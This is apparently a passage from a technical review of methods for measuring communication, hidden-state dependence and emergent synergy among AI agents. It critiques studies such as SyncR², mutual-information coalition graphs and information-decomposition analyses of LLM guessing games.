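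### Sending a signal and being affected by one

An agent can also write informative messages that have no effect on anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. The paper showed that positive signalling can occur with almost no positive listening.

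The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In each round, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions at the same time. The messages appeared to indicate what the sender would do. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, reached 0.51 in games with four actions per player. But in 98 per cent of those games, changing the message had almost no effect on what the receiver did.

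Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. No message could be useful, yet speaker consistency was 0.49, not statistically different from before. The messages still varied with the actions because each agent chose both from the same hidden layer, which had learned to separate situations by the best action. When the agents used separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.12, and it nearly vanished in the smaller and larger games. Receivers had little to gain from the messages in any case, since they could predict their opponent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

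A language model computes everything it writes from the same hidden states, so a planner's message is usually related to its later decision, whether or not the message affects another planner. A probe that predicts a planner's decision from its own messages therefore measures only signalling.

Correlating the message with the receiver's action does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the first planner tells the second whether it is sending its crew north or south. The second planner sends its own crew the same way for repairs that need two crews and the opposite way for all other repairs. If both kinds of repair are equally common, the second crew goes north half the time whatever the message is, so the mutual information between message and action is zero, even though a different message would have changed the action in every case. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example and recommend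 changing the message while holding everything else fixed.

Later surveys disagree about how much effect a message must have on a receiver to count as listening. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) keeps the original distinction and does not treat an informative signal as proof of communication. *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then rejects it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, an agent read the value 77 that another agent had stored, noted that it was incorrect, and submitted its own answer of 52. This would count as listening under the 2024 definition, though the stored value apparently did not affect the answer.

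The looser sense is hard to test in language models. Two different contexts practically never produce the same last-token state, so every message changes the hidden state of an agent that reads it, even if the agent then ignores the message. Since a changed state shows only that the agent received the message, evidence of influence has to come from the size of the change and from what the agent does next.

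### Six controls

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the experiment at a time. The table lists six ways to do so, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

| Control | Confound it removes | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that never meet | Shared training and shared prompts | The effects of having any conversation at all |
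| Partners from different conversations on the same scenario | The scenario, and habits that any conversation brings out | A seed or detail shared only within one conversation |
| Independent inputs | Related prompts and shared seeds | Influence in one direction only |
| A replayed partner who cannot respond | The effect of reading the partner's text | Recorded messages that do not fit the new conversation |
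| One changed message | Everything except that message | An irrelevant feature of the message, such as its tone |
| One agent's hidden state replaced | Everything except that state | Disruption from an unnatural state |

Suppose two planners who talk to each other choose the same order of districts in 90 per cent of runs, while planners with the same prompts who never talk do so in 65 per cent. The researcher then compares each planner with the partner from a different conversation about the same scenario, and these pairs agree in 70 per cent of cases. Talking to anyone therefore adds 5 percentage points, perhaps because planners who have to justify their plans drift towards the same conventional order. Talking to a particular partner adds another 20.

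The comparison with agents that never meet works only if the researcher removes only the contact. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* shows how to do this for a shared store. Two agents each needed a number that only the other could compute. Removing the store would also have shortened the instructions and left the agents with fewer operations, so the experimenters compared the shared store with a version in which each agent had a private store with the same interface. With private stores, the number of runs in which both agents succeeded fell from 49 of 50 to none in one implementation and from 47 of 50 to none in the other.

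Comparing real pairs with pairs recombined from different conversations does not control for causes specific to one conversation. If both members of a real pair received the same random seed or the same typing error in their briefing, they will be more alike than recombined pairs for reasons unrelated to their messages. The researcher can rule this out by giving each planner its own seed and drawing part of each prompt independently, for example by tossing one coin per planner to decide which end of town it prefers. If a probe can then read the second planner's preference from the first planner's hidden state, that information must have travelled from the second planner to the first. If the agents communicate only in text, the transcript bound implies that the information must also be in the transcript.

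Independent inputs can reveal influence in each direction, but not whether the planners keep adjusting to each other during a conversation. To test for that, the researcher replays one partner's messages from an earlier conversation, so that the partner no longer reacts to the planner. If the planner ends up as close to the recorded partner as to a live one, its own adaptation to the messages can explain the similarity. However, the recorded messages may not fit what the planner writes, so a drop in similarity could come from confusion rather than the loss of mutual adjustment.

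Replay also shows that mutual adjustment can't be detected from a single conversation. If a recording contains exactly the words a live partner would have written, the planner's hidden states are the same in both cases, apart from rounding. But a live partner could have replied differently to other messages, so researchers can detect mutual adjustment only by comparing runs in which the messages differ.

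Changing one message is easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can copy an agent's context and alter a single line. Suppose the second planner proposes starting in the north with probability 0.9 after the original message and 0.3 after an altered one. Nothing else in the context has changed, so the message must be responsible for the difference. If both messages are equally likely, the mutual information between message and proposal is about 0.30 bits, a measure Lowe and colleagues call the causal influence of communication. They advise against blanking the messages, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages carried nothing useful. A better substitute is another message that the same sender might plausibly have written. For effects over several turns, they suggest sampling a few alternatives and following each one for a limited time.

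Changing the message shows how the receiver responds to a text, but not which part of the sender's internal state produced that text. To investigate this, a researcher can take the first planner's hidden state from a run in which it reported a flood in the north, insert that state into a run with a flood in the south, and let the conversation continue. If the second planner's hidden state and plan then change as they would after a northern flood, the first planner's representation of the flood has affected both.

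Neuroscientists have proposed the same step for people. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, argue that recordings cannot show whether synchrony between brains helps people interact, so experimenters need to stimulate several brains at once. Language models allow a further check that would be impossible with people. The researcher can replace the first planner's hidden state, then force that planner to write exactly the same words as before. If text is the only link between the planners, the second planner's states must stay the same, apart from rounding. Any larger change means the planners are connected in some way that the transcript does not record.

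## Dependence between the hidden states of different agents

If a researcher can predict one agent's hidden states from another's, the two sets of states are statistically dependent, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for this dependence in role-played conversations. They called it neural synchrony, after the synchrony between human brains, and stress that the name is a metaphor. Berg and colleagues used mutual information between hidden states to sort agents into coalitions. Both teams found clear patterns, but the agents in both studies shared much of their input.

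### Predicting a partner's hidden state

The conversations took place in Sotopia, an environment in which language models play characters with social goals. In one scenario, two friends have to choose music. One wants to hear a favourite band's new album and the other wants something classical and peaceful. In another, a buyer and a seller haggle over a leather loveseat. Zhang and colleagues used 90 scenarios, each with five different pairs of characters, for 450 conversations of up to eight turns, and ran the whole set with three random seeds.

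Six open models played the characters, three of them versions of Mistral-7B and three of them Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model talked to every other model and to a second copy of itself, which gave 21 pairs. Six pairs were all Mistral, six were all Llama, and nine had one of each. At every turn, the researchers saved every layer's hidden state at the last prompt token.

They then fitted a linear map from one agent's states to its partner's. If *x* is the first agent's state at some layer, and *y* is the partner's state at some layer on its next turn, the map predicts

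*ŷ* = *xW* + *b*

where *W* is a table of coefficients and *b* is a constant vector. Ridge regression, the method they used, chooses *W* and *b* to minimise

sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of squared coefficients

The second term, with *λ* set to 0.1, penalises large coefficients, which often fit accidents in the training data. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted the map on 80 per cent of 6,500 examples and tested it on the rest, and they never split a conversation between the two sets. They scored the predictions with

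R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect map scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and a map that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers between them. SyncR² summarises the scores for these pairs in one number. For each layer of the first agent, it takes the best score that layer achieves in predicting any of the partner's layers, counts negative scores as zero, and averages the results. If an agent had only three layers, with best scores of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, the result would be (0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.3. The researchers then repeat the calculation from the partner's states to the first agent's and average the two directions.

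Two copies of Mistral-7B v0.2 had a SyncR² of 0.46, two copies of Llama-3-8B had 0.75, and a conversation between the two models gave 0.55. More flexible maps did not consistently improve these scores. A small two-layer network scored 0.60 for the mixed pair, up from 0.55, but 0.59 for the two Llama copies, down from 0.75.

### Shared text and the two controls

Such scores can arise without either agent representing the other, because the agents' prompts overlap. When the second agent takes its turn, its prompt contains the whole conversation the first agent just read, plus the first agent's reply. A last-token state practically identifies the prompt that produced it, so both agents' states carry information about much the same text. A linear map can translate this shared information, such as the fact that they are haggling over a loveseat and are still $10 apart, from one model's coordinates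 into the other's.

The scenario is another shared input. Each scenario occurs with five pairs of characters, so almost every scenario in the test conversations also occurs in the training conversations. If half of the variance in the partner's states came from differences between scenarios, a map that only identified the scenario and returned the partner's average state for it would have an R² of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores hardly change when no pair of characters occurs in both the training and test sets, but the same scenarios could still occur in both.

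They used two controls to show that SyncR² measures more than shared context. In one, they replaced an agent with a passive reader that received the same background and conversation history but no instruction to play a character or reply. SyncR² fell significantly, and they concluded that synchrony depends on social engagement.

But a passive reader given the active agent's exact prompt would have had the same hidden states, apart from rounding, and therefore the same SyncR². The score could fall only because the text was different. The active agent and its partner have both just read an instruction to answer in character and are about to begin a reply. The last-token state of a model without that instruction is likely to hold different information. The control therefore measures the effect of a common cause, the similar instructions given to both agents.

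In the other control, the researchers paired each state with a state from one or more turns later in the partner's sequence, and SyncR² collapsed. This is evidence against the scenario alone explaining the dependence, because the scenario stays the same throughout the conversation. Shared text could still explain it, because each extra turn adds messages to the partner's prompt that the first agent had not yet read.

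The collapse may also be less complete than it looks. The states of the larger models contain 4,096 numbers, so predicting a single number in the partner's state takes 4,096 coefficients. With only about 5,200 training examples, a map with that many coefficients fits a lot of noise. If the data are normally distributed and there is no penalty, its error on new examples is about 4.7 times the variance that the best linear map would leave unexplained. If the best map explained 90 per cent of the variance, the test score would be 1 − 4.7 × 0.10 = 0.53. If it explained 75 per cent, the score would be 1 − 4.7 × 0.25 = −0.18, which SyncR² counts as zero. The ridge penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on the scale of the hidden states, but two agents' states can still be closely related and have a SyncR² of zero.

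The comparison with brains is misleading here. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* used simulated brain recordings to test what synchrony measures respond to. Shuffling what the participants saw while keeping the timing of events reduced synchrony only slightly, which suggests that these measures mostly follow shared timing. Language-model agents produce one state per turn and have no such timing to share. A linear map between their states can use only the content of those states, most of which comes from the conversation both agents have read.

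A more direct control would compare each agent with a partner from a different conversation on the same scenario, as Burgess did with people who had never met. Zhang and colleagues did not report this comparison. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) made it for words rather than hidden states. Its agents played a reference game, in which players describe abstract tangram figures so that their partner can tell which one they mean. Average word overlap was 0.979 between real partners and 0.982 between agents that had not played together, so the high overlap was not evidence that partners had developed a vocabulary of their own. Human partners did overlap more with each other than with strangers. People settled on short labels such as "the batman", while the agents wrote such exhaustive geometric descriptions that any two of them used nearly all the same words.

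In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two of the models name their current emotion at the start of every turn and hid this word from the partner. Classifiers trained on the partner's hidden states could still predict the emotion better than a guess based on how often each emotion occurred. The researchers see this as initial evidence that the agents reason about each other's mental states. However, the partner may simply have read the emotion in the messages, since an angry character usually writes an angry message. To show that the partner's hidden states contain more information about the emotion than the messages do, the classifiers would have to outperform one that sees only the transcript.

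### Synchrony and social performance

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether more synchronised pairs handle social situations better. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the conversations on seven criteria, including whether the characters achieved their goals and behaved believably. The correlations between SyncR² and the overall grade were very high. The researchers then recalculated them while controlling for the models' scores on two other tests, one of following instructions and one of reasoning over long texts:

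| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation | Controlling for instruction following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral with Llama | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Within Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Most of the correlation within the Llama family disappears once instruction following is held constant. The paper describes the remaining correlations as positive and significant. But with six pairs and one control variable, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in the usual two-sided test, so neither 0.27 nor 0.81 is significant.

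Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the six pairs as independent when they are made up of only three models. If each model has its own level of synchrony and its own level of social skill, and a pair's scores are the averages of its members' levels, then the correlation over the six pairs equals the correlation over the three models. If the two levels are unrelated and normally distributed, three models will still give a correlation of 0.88 or more about 16 per cent of the time.

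Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more recent models had both higher synchrony and better grades. One plausible reason is that weak models often break the required format or fall out of character, which would make both agents' contexts less predictable and lower the grade. Four of the six models followed instructions too unreliably to be used in the experiment on emotions.

Synchrony also increased with the closeness of the characters, from strangers to romantic partners. But characters who know each other well may write more predictable messages, so this is weak evidence of a bond between the agents.

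All these results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that a causal claim would need experiments that intervene on the models. Neuroscientists have begun to run such experiments on people. Novembre and Iannetti describe one in which weak alternating currents, synchronized across two people's motor cortices, helped them coordinate their finger tapping. In another, synchronized stimulation of a student and an instructor improved the student's learning.

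### Removing shared activity from one agent

The closest equivalent for artificial agents comes from a different team, which used networks much smaller than language models. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to move around a tiled arena. One agent, the explorer, earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and the other, the chaser, earned them for colliding with the explorer. Each agent was a recurrent network of 256 units, and they shared no weights.

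The researchers looked for pairs of directions, one in each agent's activity, along which the two agents varied together. They found significantly more of these shared dimensions in trained chasers and explorers than in agents trained without a reward for collisions, which had almost none even when they could see just as much of the arena. When the researchers removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity before it chose each move, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of random variation had no significant effect.

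The removed activity therefore contributed to the chase. But a chaser has to represent where the explorer is and what it is doing, and the explorer's own activity depends on the same things, so this representation will vary with the explorer's activity. A chaser that loses it has less information about the explorer. The experiment shows that an agent needs information about its partner to pursue it, but not that the two agents share anything beyond that information.

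Zhang, Phi and colleagues also recorded neurons in pairs of interacting mice. Activity in the two brains correlated above chance when the mice were together, but activity in mice from different pairs did not. This comparison is missing for SyncR².

### A graph of mutual information

SyncR² describes one pair at a time. For larger groups, Berg and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents and treat the results as a graph. The agents are its points, and the line between two agents has their mutual information as its weight. The method then looks for the best place to cut the graph in two. Suppose four agents have these values, in bits:

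| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |

The natural division puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other. The method aims for a low normalised cut, which divides the weight of the cut lines by the total connections of each side and adds the two results. Minimising the weight of the cut lines alone would often split off one poorly connected agent. Each agent's connections sum to 0.8. Separating the two pairs cuts four lines with a total weight of 0.4, and each side has connections of 1.6, so the normalised cut is 0.4/1.6 + 0.4/1.6 = 0.5. Splitting off A alone gives 0.8/0.8 + 0.8/2.4 = 1.33, and dividing A and C from B and D gives 1.75.

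Larger groups have too many possible cuts to try them all, so the method uses an approximation from graph theory. If *M* is the table of mutual information, with zeros on the diagonal, and *D* is a matrix with each agent's total connections on its diagonal, the method computes

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *M* *D*^(−1/2)

where *I* is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of *L* is a vector that *L* only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler vector, named after the mathematician Miroslav Fiedler. It has one number per agent, and agents whose numbers have the same sign go on the same side of the cut. In the example, the Fiedler vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other.

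Φ-spectral is the share of all mutual information that crosses the cut, here 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The within/across ratio is the average mutual information within the two sides divided by the average across them, here 0.6/0.1 = 6. A low Φ-spectral and a high ratio indicate two coalitions, while a ratio near 1 means that the two sides are not really separate groups.

*When Wholes Resist Decomposition* (Bailey and Schneider, 2026) introduced Φ-spectral, a measure of how far a system resists being divided. The symbol comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses Φ for a system's irreducibility to its parts. Bailey and Schneider emphasise that Φ-spectral does not estimate that quantity. It is calculated from observed correlations between pairs, while the theory's Φ depends on what would happen if someone intervened on the system.

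Their simulations of 50 oscillators, measured in windows of only ten time steps, also show how the measure can go wrong. Oscillators with no coupling had a moderate Φ-spectral instead of zero, because short series often look related by chance. When all 50 oscillators moved identically, every line in the graph had nearly the same weight, so the choice of cut became arbitrary and the score fluctuated meaninglessly. If all the weights are equal and the cut divides 50 agents into halves, 625 of the 1,225 lines cross it and Φ-spectral is 0.51. This holds whether the weights come from estimation error or from perfect synchrony, so the score alone cannot distinguish unrelated agents from identical ones.

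### The coalition game and its common inputs

Berg and colleagues tested the method on twelve small networks that learned a coordination game by trial and error. The agents were divided into three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every episode, an agent chose one of four actions. Its reward depended on how much of its group chose the most popular action, with a bonus if its pair partner made the same choice. After 20,000 episodes, the first cut separated one group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run.

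In a second experiment, two agents from different groups swapped places after 10,000 episodes. Rewards dipped briefly and then returned to their old level, but the mutual information between hidden states changed, and the method found the new groups in all five runs.

As a negative control, the researchers then tested agents that behave alike without any coupling. They trained twelve other agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed random networks. Agents that imitated the same network agreed with each other 98.4 per cent of the time when they received the same input. To measure mutual information, the researchers instead gave each agent its own random inputs. The within/across ratio was then 1.01, and the cut did not isolate any of the three groups. Two methods that sorted the agents by behaviour recovered all three groups perfectly, even though the agents were uncoupled. The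 hidden-state measurement also showed the groups when the researchers repeated it with the same inputs for all agents. They concluded that independent inputs are necessary to remove this effect of shared inputs.

In each episode of the coalition game, every agent in a group received the same target, one of four options, and the two members of a pair shared a second target. The agents had no memory of earlier episodes and exchanged no messages. If training paused while the researchers recorded the hidden states, each state depended only on the agent's fixed weights and its current input. Any mutual information between two agents' hidden states must then have come from the targets they both received.

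The amounts of dependence fit this explanation. A choice among four equally likely targets carries two bits. If the targets are drawn independently, group-mates can share up to two bits, pair partners up to four, and agents from different groups none. The researchers found the same order, with the strongest dependence inside pairs, less between the pairs of a group, and little between groups. If they had given each agent its own targets during the measurement, as in the negative control, the coalitions would have disappeared.

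Given the control, the positive result is therefore not evidence of coupling. The control is also less informative than it seems. Networks with independent inputs, no memory and no messages cannot have any mutual information between their hidden states, however they were trained, so the ratio had to be near 1 even for agents that had learned to coordinate.

The swap has the same problem, because an agent that moves to another group starts receiving that group's target. Its mutual information would therefore shift to the new group even if it learned nothing. Even untrained networks would probably show the three groups, since random weights also pass on information about the input.

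The method did recover from hidden states which agents were receiving the same information. An operator could use it to discover, for example, that four of the planners are reading the same outdated map. A test for coupling would need agents that can influence each other, perhaps by seeing each other's last move, but otherwise receive independent inputs.

### Four names in one prompt

In the paper's language-model experiments, Berg and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, short texts about four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. They recorded the hidden states at the four names, halfway through the model's 28 layers, and treated each name as an agent. A single network processed all four names in one pass over the same text, so the experiments did not involve interacting agents.

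When the text put the four people into two teams, the cut matched the teams in all five sets of 200 prompts. When the text described a single team, the cut matched that division in only one of the five sets, about what chance would produce. The cut also matched the teams when the text reassigned people, and when the text described who worked with whom without mentioning teams. When the team labels contradicted the described interactions, the cut matched the labels.

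The researchers shuffled the names between roles and varied which team came first. But in their examples of the two-team texts, teammates' names are always close together, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob". Hidden states at neighbouring names may be more closely related simply because they share more of the preceding text. A further control could separate the teammates' names, for example with "Alice and Carol lead different teams, with Bob helping Alice and Dave helping Carol".

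The effects were also small, with a within/across ratio of 1.086 for two teams and 1.004 for one, partly because of sampling error. The researchers sorted the activity of individual neurons into eight categories and estimated mutual information from 200 prompts. With that method, the estimate for two unrelated neurons averages about (8 − 1)²/(2 × 200) = 0.12 nats, or 0.18 bits. The average estimate for two names was 0.43 with two teams and 0.19 with one. Sampling error could therefore account for about two thirds of the one-team value if the estimates are in nats, or nearly all of it if they are in bits. Because this error adds roughly the same amount to every pair, it pushes the ratio towards 1 but does not create the division into teams.

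Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a network's representation of four characters differs from a coalition of four agents. The experiment shows that a model can represent which characters in a story belong together. It is still unknown whether four separate planners would show a similar pattern after working in two teams.

### Agreement in words and in hidden states

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, recorded hidden states from agents talking to each other. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them argue for ten rounds about a choice between two options, such as whether a manager should reach a target at other people's expense. Every reply ended with the agent's current choice, which the researchers deleted before the other agent read the message. They used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

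A linear probe predicted whether an agent's choice matched its partner's latest one, using the hidden state at the token where the agent stated its choice. The researchers used the probe's output as a measure of internal agreement. This measure was erratic within individual conversations, changing direction on 54 to 71 per cent of turns, depending on the model and the topic, although the agents seldom changed their stated choices.

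Averages over many conversations were more orderly, and the share of pairs that agreed in words roughly followed a Markov process, in which the chance of agreeing in the next round depends only on whether the pair agrees now. For example, if 20 per cent of disagreeing pairs come to agree in each round, 5 per cent of agreeing pairs stop agreeing, and all pairs disagree at first, then 20 per cent agree after one round and 35 per cent after two. The share levels off at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent. The Markov model's predictions differed from the observed shares by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate.

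Simhi and colleagues then related average internal agreement to the share predicted by this process, using a curve of the form

internal agreement ≈ *α* × (share of agreeing pairs)^*γ* + *β*

A score of 0.5 means the curve fits no better than a constant. For Ministral, the curve scored 0.67 on average, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.42. The curve fit worse than a constant in four of the fifteen combinations of model and topic, and in those four, internal agreement hardly changed over the conversation.

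This link is partly built in, because the probe was trained to detect stated agreement and should give higher readings when more pairs agree. The irregular readings in single conversations matter more in practice, because they mean an operator cannot rely on this probe to tell whether two particular planners have really come to agree.

The researchers also report that agents' internal agreement lags behind their stated agreement. After an agent had adopted its partner's choice, its readings still differed from those of agents that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next three turns. The agent may give in before it is fully convinced. However, its context still contains its own arguments for the opposite choice, while the context of an agent that agreed from the start contains none. This would make the hidden states differ even if both agents were equally committed.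 Agents used more hedging phrases after changing their minds, which fits either explanation.

The probe uses one agent's hidden state at a time to estimate that agent's stance towards its partner. Simhi and colleagues did not test whether the two agents' states depend on each other in ways that the text they had both read does not explain.

### What comparisons between pairs miss

Even a perfect measurement of every pair of agents can miss dependence within a group. Suppose planners A and B each choose north or south at random, and planner C chooses north exactly when A and B differ. Every pair then has zero mutual information. Φ-spectral is also zero, by definition, and the graph shows three unrelated agents, although their total correlation is one bit.

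SyncR² would fail in the same way, because neither A's state nor B's alone helps predict C's choice. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and accept it because pairs are manageable. Their twelve agents form 66 pairs but 4,083 groups of two or more.

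## Information that a group of agents carries only jointly

A researcher can find information that comparisons between pairs miss by choosing a target and measuring how much of the information about it comes from single agents and how much comes only from several together. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a method for this, partial information decomposition, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010).

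### Three equations for four unknowns

For two agents, the method divides their joint information about the target into a redundant part, a synergistic part and, for each agent, a unique part that the other lacks. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the agents' states and *Y* is the target, then

I(*X*₁;*Y*) = redundant + unique to agent 1

I(*X*₂;*Y*) = redundant + unique to agent 2

I(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

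A researcher can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. The researcher has to add a rule for calculating one of the parts, usually the redundancy. Without such a rule, the equations determine only a difference:

synergistic − redundant = I(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) − I(*X*₁;*Y*) − I(*X*₂;*Y*)

A rule that finds more redundancy in the same data therefore finds exactly as much extra synergy.

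When two agents hold independent random bits and the target is both bits, this difference is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Redundancy and synergy must be equal, but two well-known rules disagree about their size:

| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each agent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's minimum | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Identity property | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Williams and Beer's rule finds how much information each agent provides about each possible value of the target, keeps the smaller amount for each value, and averages the results. If the target is (0, 1), the first agent's 0 rules out half of the four possibilities, and so does the second agent's 1, so each provides one bit. The same holds for the other three values, so the rule gives a redundancy of one bit. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the two agents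 provide the same amount of information about different things. They proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the agents when the target is a copy of both their states. For independent bits, the redundancy must then be zero.

Harder and colleagues found a rule with the identity property for two agents, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no decomposition that also covers larger groups can combine this property with Williams and Beer's basic requirements and non-negative parts. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among them. Some approaches allow negative parts, interpreted as misinformation. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two agents to 18 for three and 166 for four, so nobody can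 calculate the full decomposition for ten agents.

A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(*X*₁;*Y*) and I(*X*₂;*Y*). This is the most redundancy the equations allow without making a unique part negative, so it also produces the most synergy. When the target is whether two independent bits are both 1 (their logical AND), this rule gives 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses the same example to illustrate another definition of synergy. Under that definition, synergy is how much someone could disclose about the target without revealing anything about either bit, which is 0.31 bits here.

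### A score for the whole group

The practical emergence criterion avoids the choice of a redundancy rule. A researcher picks a group signal *V* that depends on all the agents, such as the total of their guesses, and asks how well it predicts its own next value. The researcher then subtracts what each agent's current state predicts about that value:

score = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*Xₖ* now; *V* next)

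A positive score means that the signal predicts its future better than the agents' separate predictions do when added up.

Suppose two agents each receive a new random bit every round. Whether the two bits differ stays the same within each run but varies between runs. If the group signal is whether the bits differ, its current value determines its next value and so provides 1 bit of information about it. Neither agent's bit alone provides any information about that next value, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

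Suppose ten agents all copy one random bit that persists from round to round, and the group signal is that bit. The signal again provides 1 bit about its next value, and each agent provides the same bit. The score is 1 − 10 × 1 = −9 bits, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times. A group with some synergy and a lot of redundancy can therefore score below zero, and Riedl and Rosas call a negative score inconclusive.

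A positive score is not evidence of interaction either. In the example with two changing bits, a dealer could hand out the bits so that their relation persists without the agents interacting. A group can also score above zero without a dealer. Suppose two unconnected agents each toss a coin and leave it lying for many rounds, and the group signal is the number of heads. That number has 1.5 bits of uncertainty and predicts its next value perfectly, while each coin alone provides 0.5 bits about that next value. The score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5 bits. Anything that makes individual agents steady over time can have this effect.

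### Ten agents and a hidden total

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Riedl applied these measures to the guessing game in which agents learn only whether their last total was too high or too low. The game comes from research on human groups. If the target is 55 and all ten agents guess 5, the total of 50 is too low; if all guess 6, the total of 60 is too high. They can reach 55 if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but they cannot discuss who does which.

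Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Increasing the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's output more random, raised the odds by about 50 per cent. For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents with each of three prompts. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.

The plain prompt told agents to guess a whole number from 0 to 50 using binary search, which means guessing the middle of the range still open after feedback. The persona prompt added a character to each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls it the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds. One agent given this prompt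 reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, its 8 would cover the lower part of the range.

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess and sorted the results into two categories, high and low. The group signal was the group's error, meaning its total minus the target. Besides the practical criterion, he calculated emergence capacity. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, he used Williams and Beer's rule to find how much synergistic information the two agents' current guesses carry about the pair's next guesses, and then he took the median.

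Emergence capacity has the weakness illustrated by the example of the two copied bits. Liardi and colleagues compare that example to two time series that each depend strongly on their own past and hardly at all on each other. If two unconnected agents each repeat their last category nine times in ten, Williams and Beer's rule gives 0.53 bits of synergy. Showing that a group's synergy comes from interaction therefore requires a baseline that preserves each agent's dependence on its own past.

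Riedl used two shuffles as baselines. The row shuffle randomly redistributes each round's guesses among the agents. This keeps the round's total but removes consistent roles, such as one agent's tendency to guess low. According to the paper's main text, the column shuffle shifts agents in time relative to one another, which would preserve each agent's habits but break the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, however, it moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together, which keeps the agents aligned and disrupts their individual habits. Two unconnected agents that tend to repeat themselves could therefore score above this baseline.

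Two further corrections reduce this problem. First, Riedl removed each agent's linear trend over time, though an agent that alternates between high and low has no such trend. Second, he compared the groups with simulated agents that follow a fixed binary search and ignore each other. These agents usually oscillate around the target and succeed only if the target happens to be divisible by the size of the group.

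### How strong the synergy was

On the practical criterion, 21 of the 600 groups (3.5 per cent) had a p-value below 0.05 when Riedl compared them with their shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce about 30 (5 per cent). The share was 5.8 per cent with three categories instead of two, and about 5 per cent with only the first 15 rounds. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all groups using Fisher's method, the result was significant at *p* < 10⁻¹⁶ within every condition.

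These two findings are compatible, but only if the effect is small and widespread. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln *p* over all groups, and 600 groups without any effect would total about 1,200. With 200 shuffles per group, the usual formula cannot give a p-value below 1/201. Even if all 21 significant groups had that value and the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be about 1,198. The combined result must therefore come from many groups that scored slightly higher than most of their shuffled versions, unless it is an artefact. If the calculation records a p-value of zero whenever no shuffle beats the real group, a single such group makes the total infinite.

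Riedl also subtracted the median score of each group's shuffled versions from that group's score. With time trends removed, the median corrected score was 0.07. A corrected score above zero means a group scored higher than its shuffled versions typically did, so a group can pass this test with a negative raw score.

The theory-of-mind prompt did not produce the strongest evidence of synergy on most of the tests:

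| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
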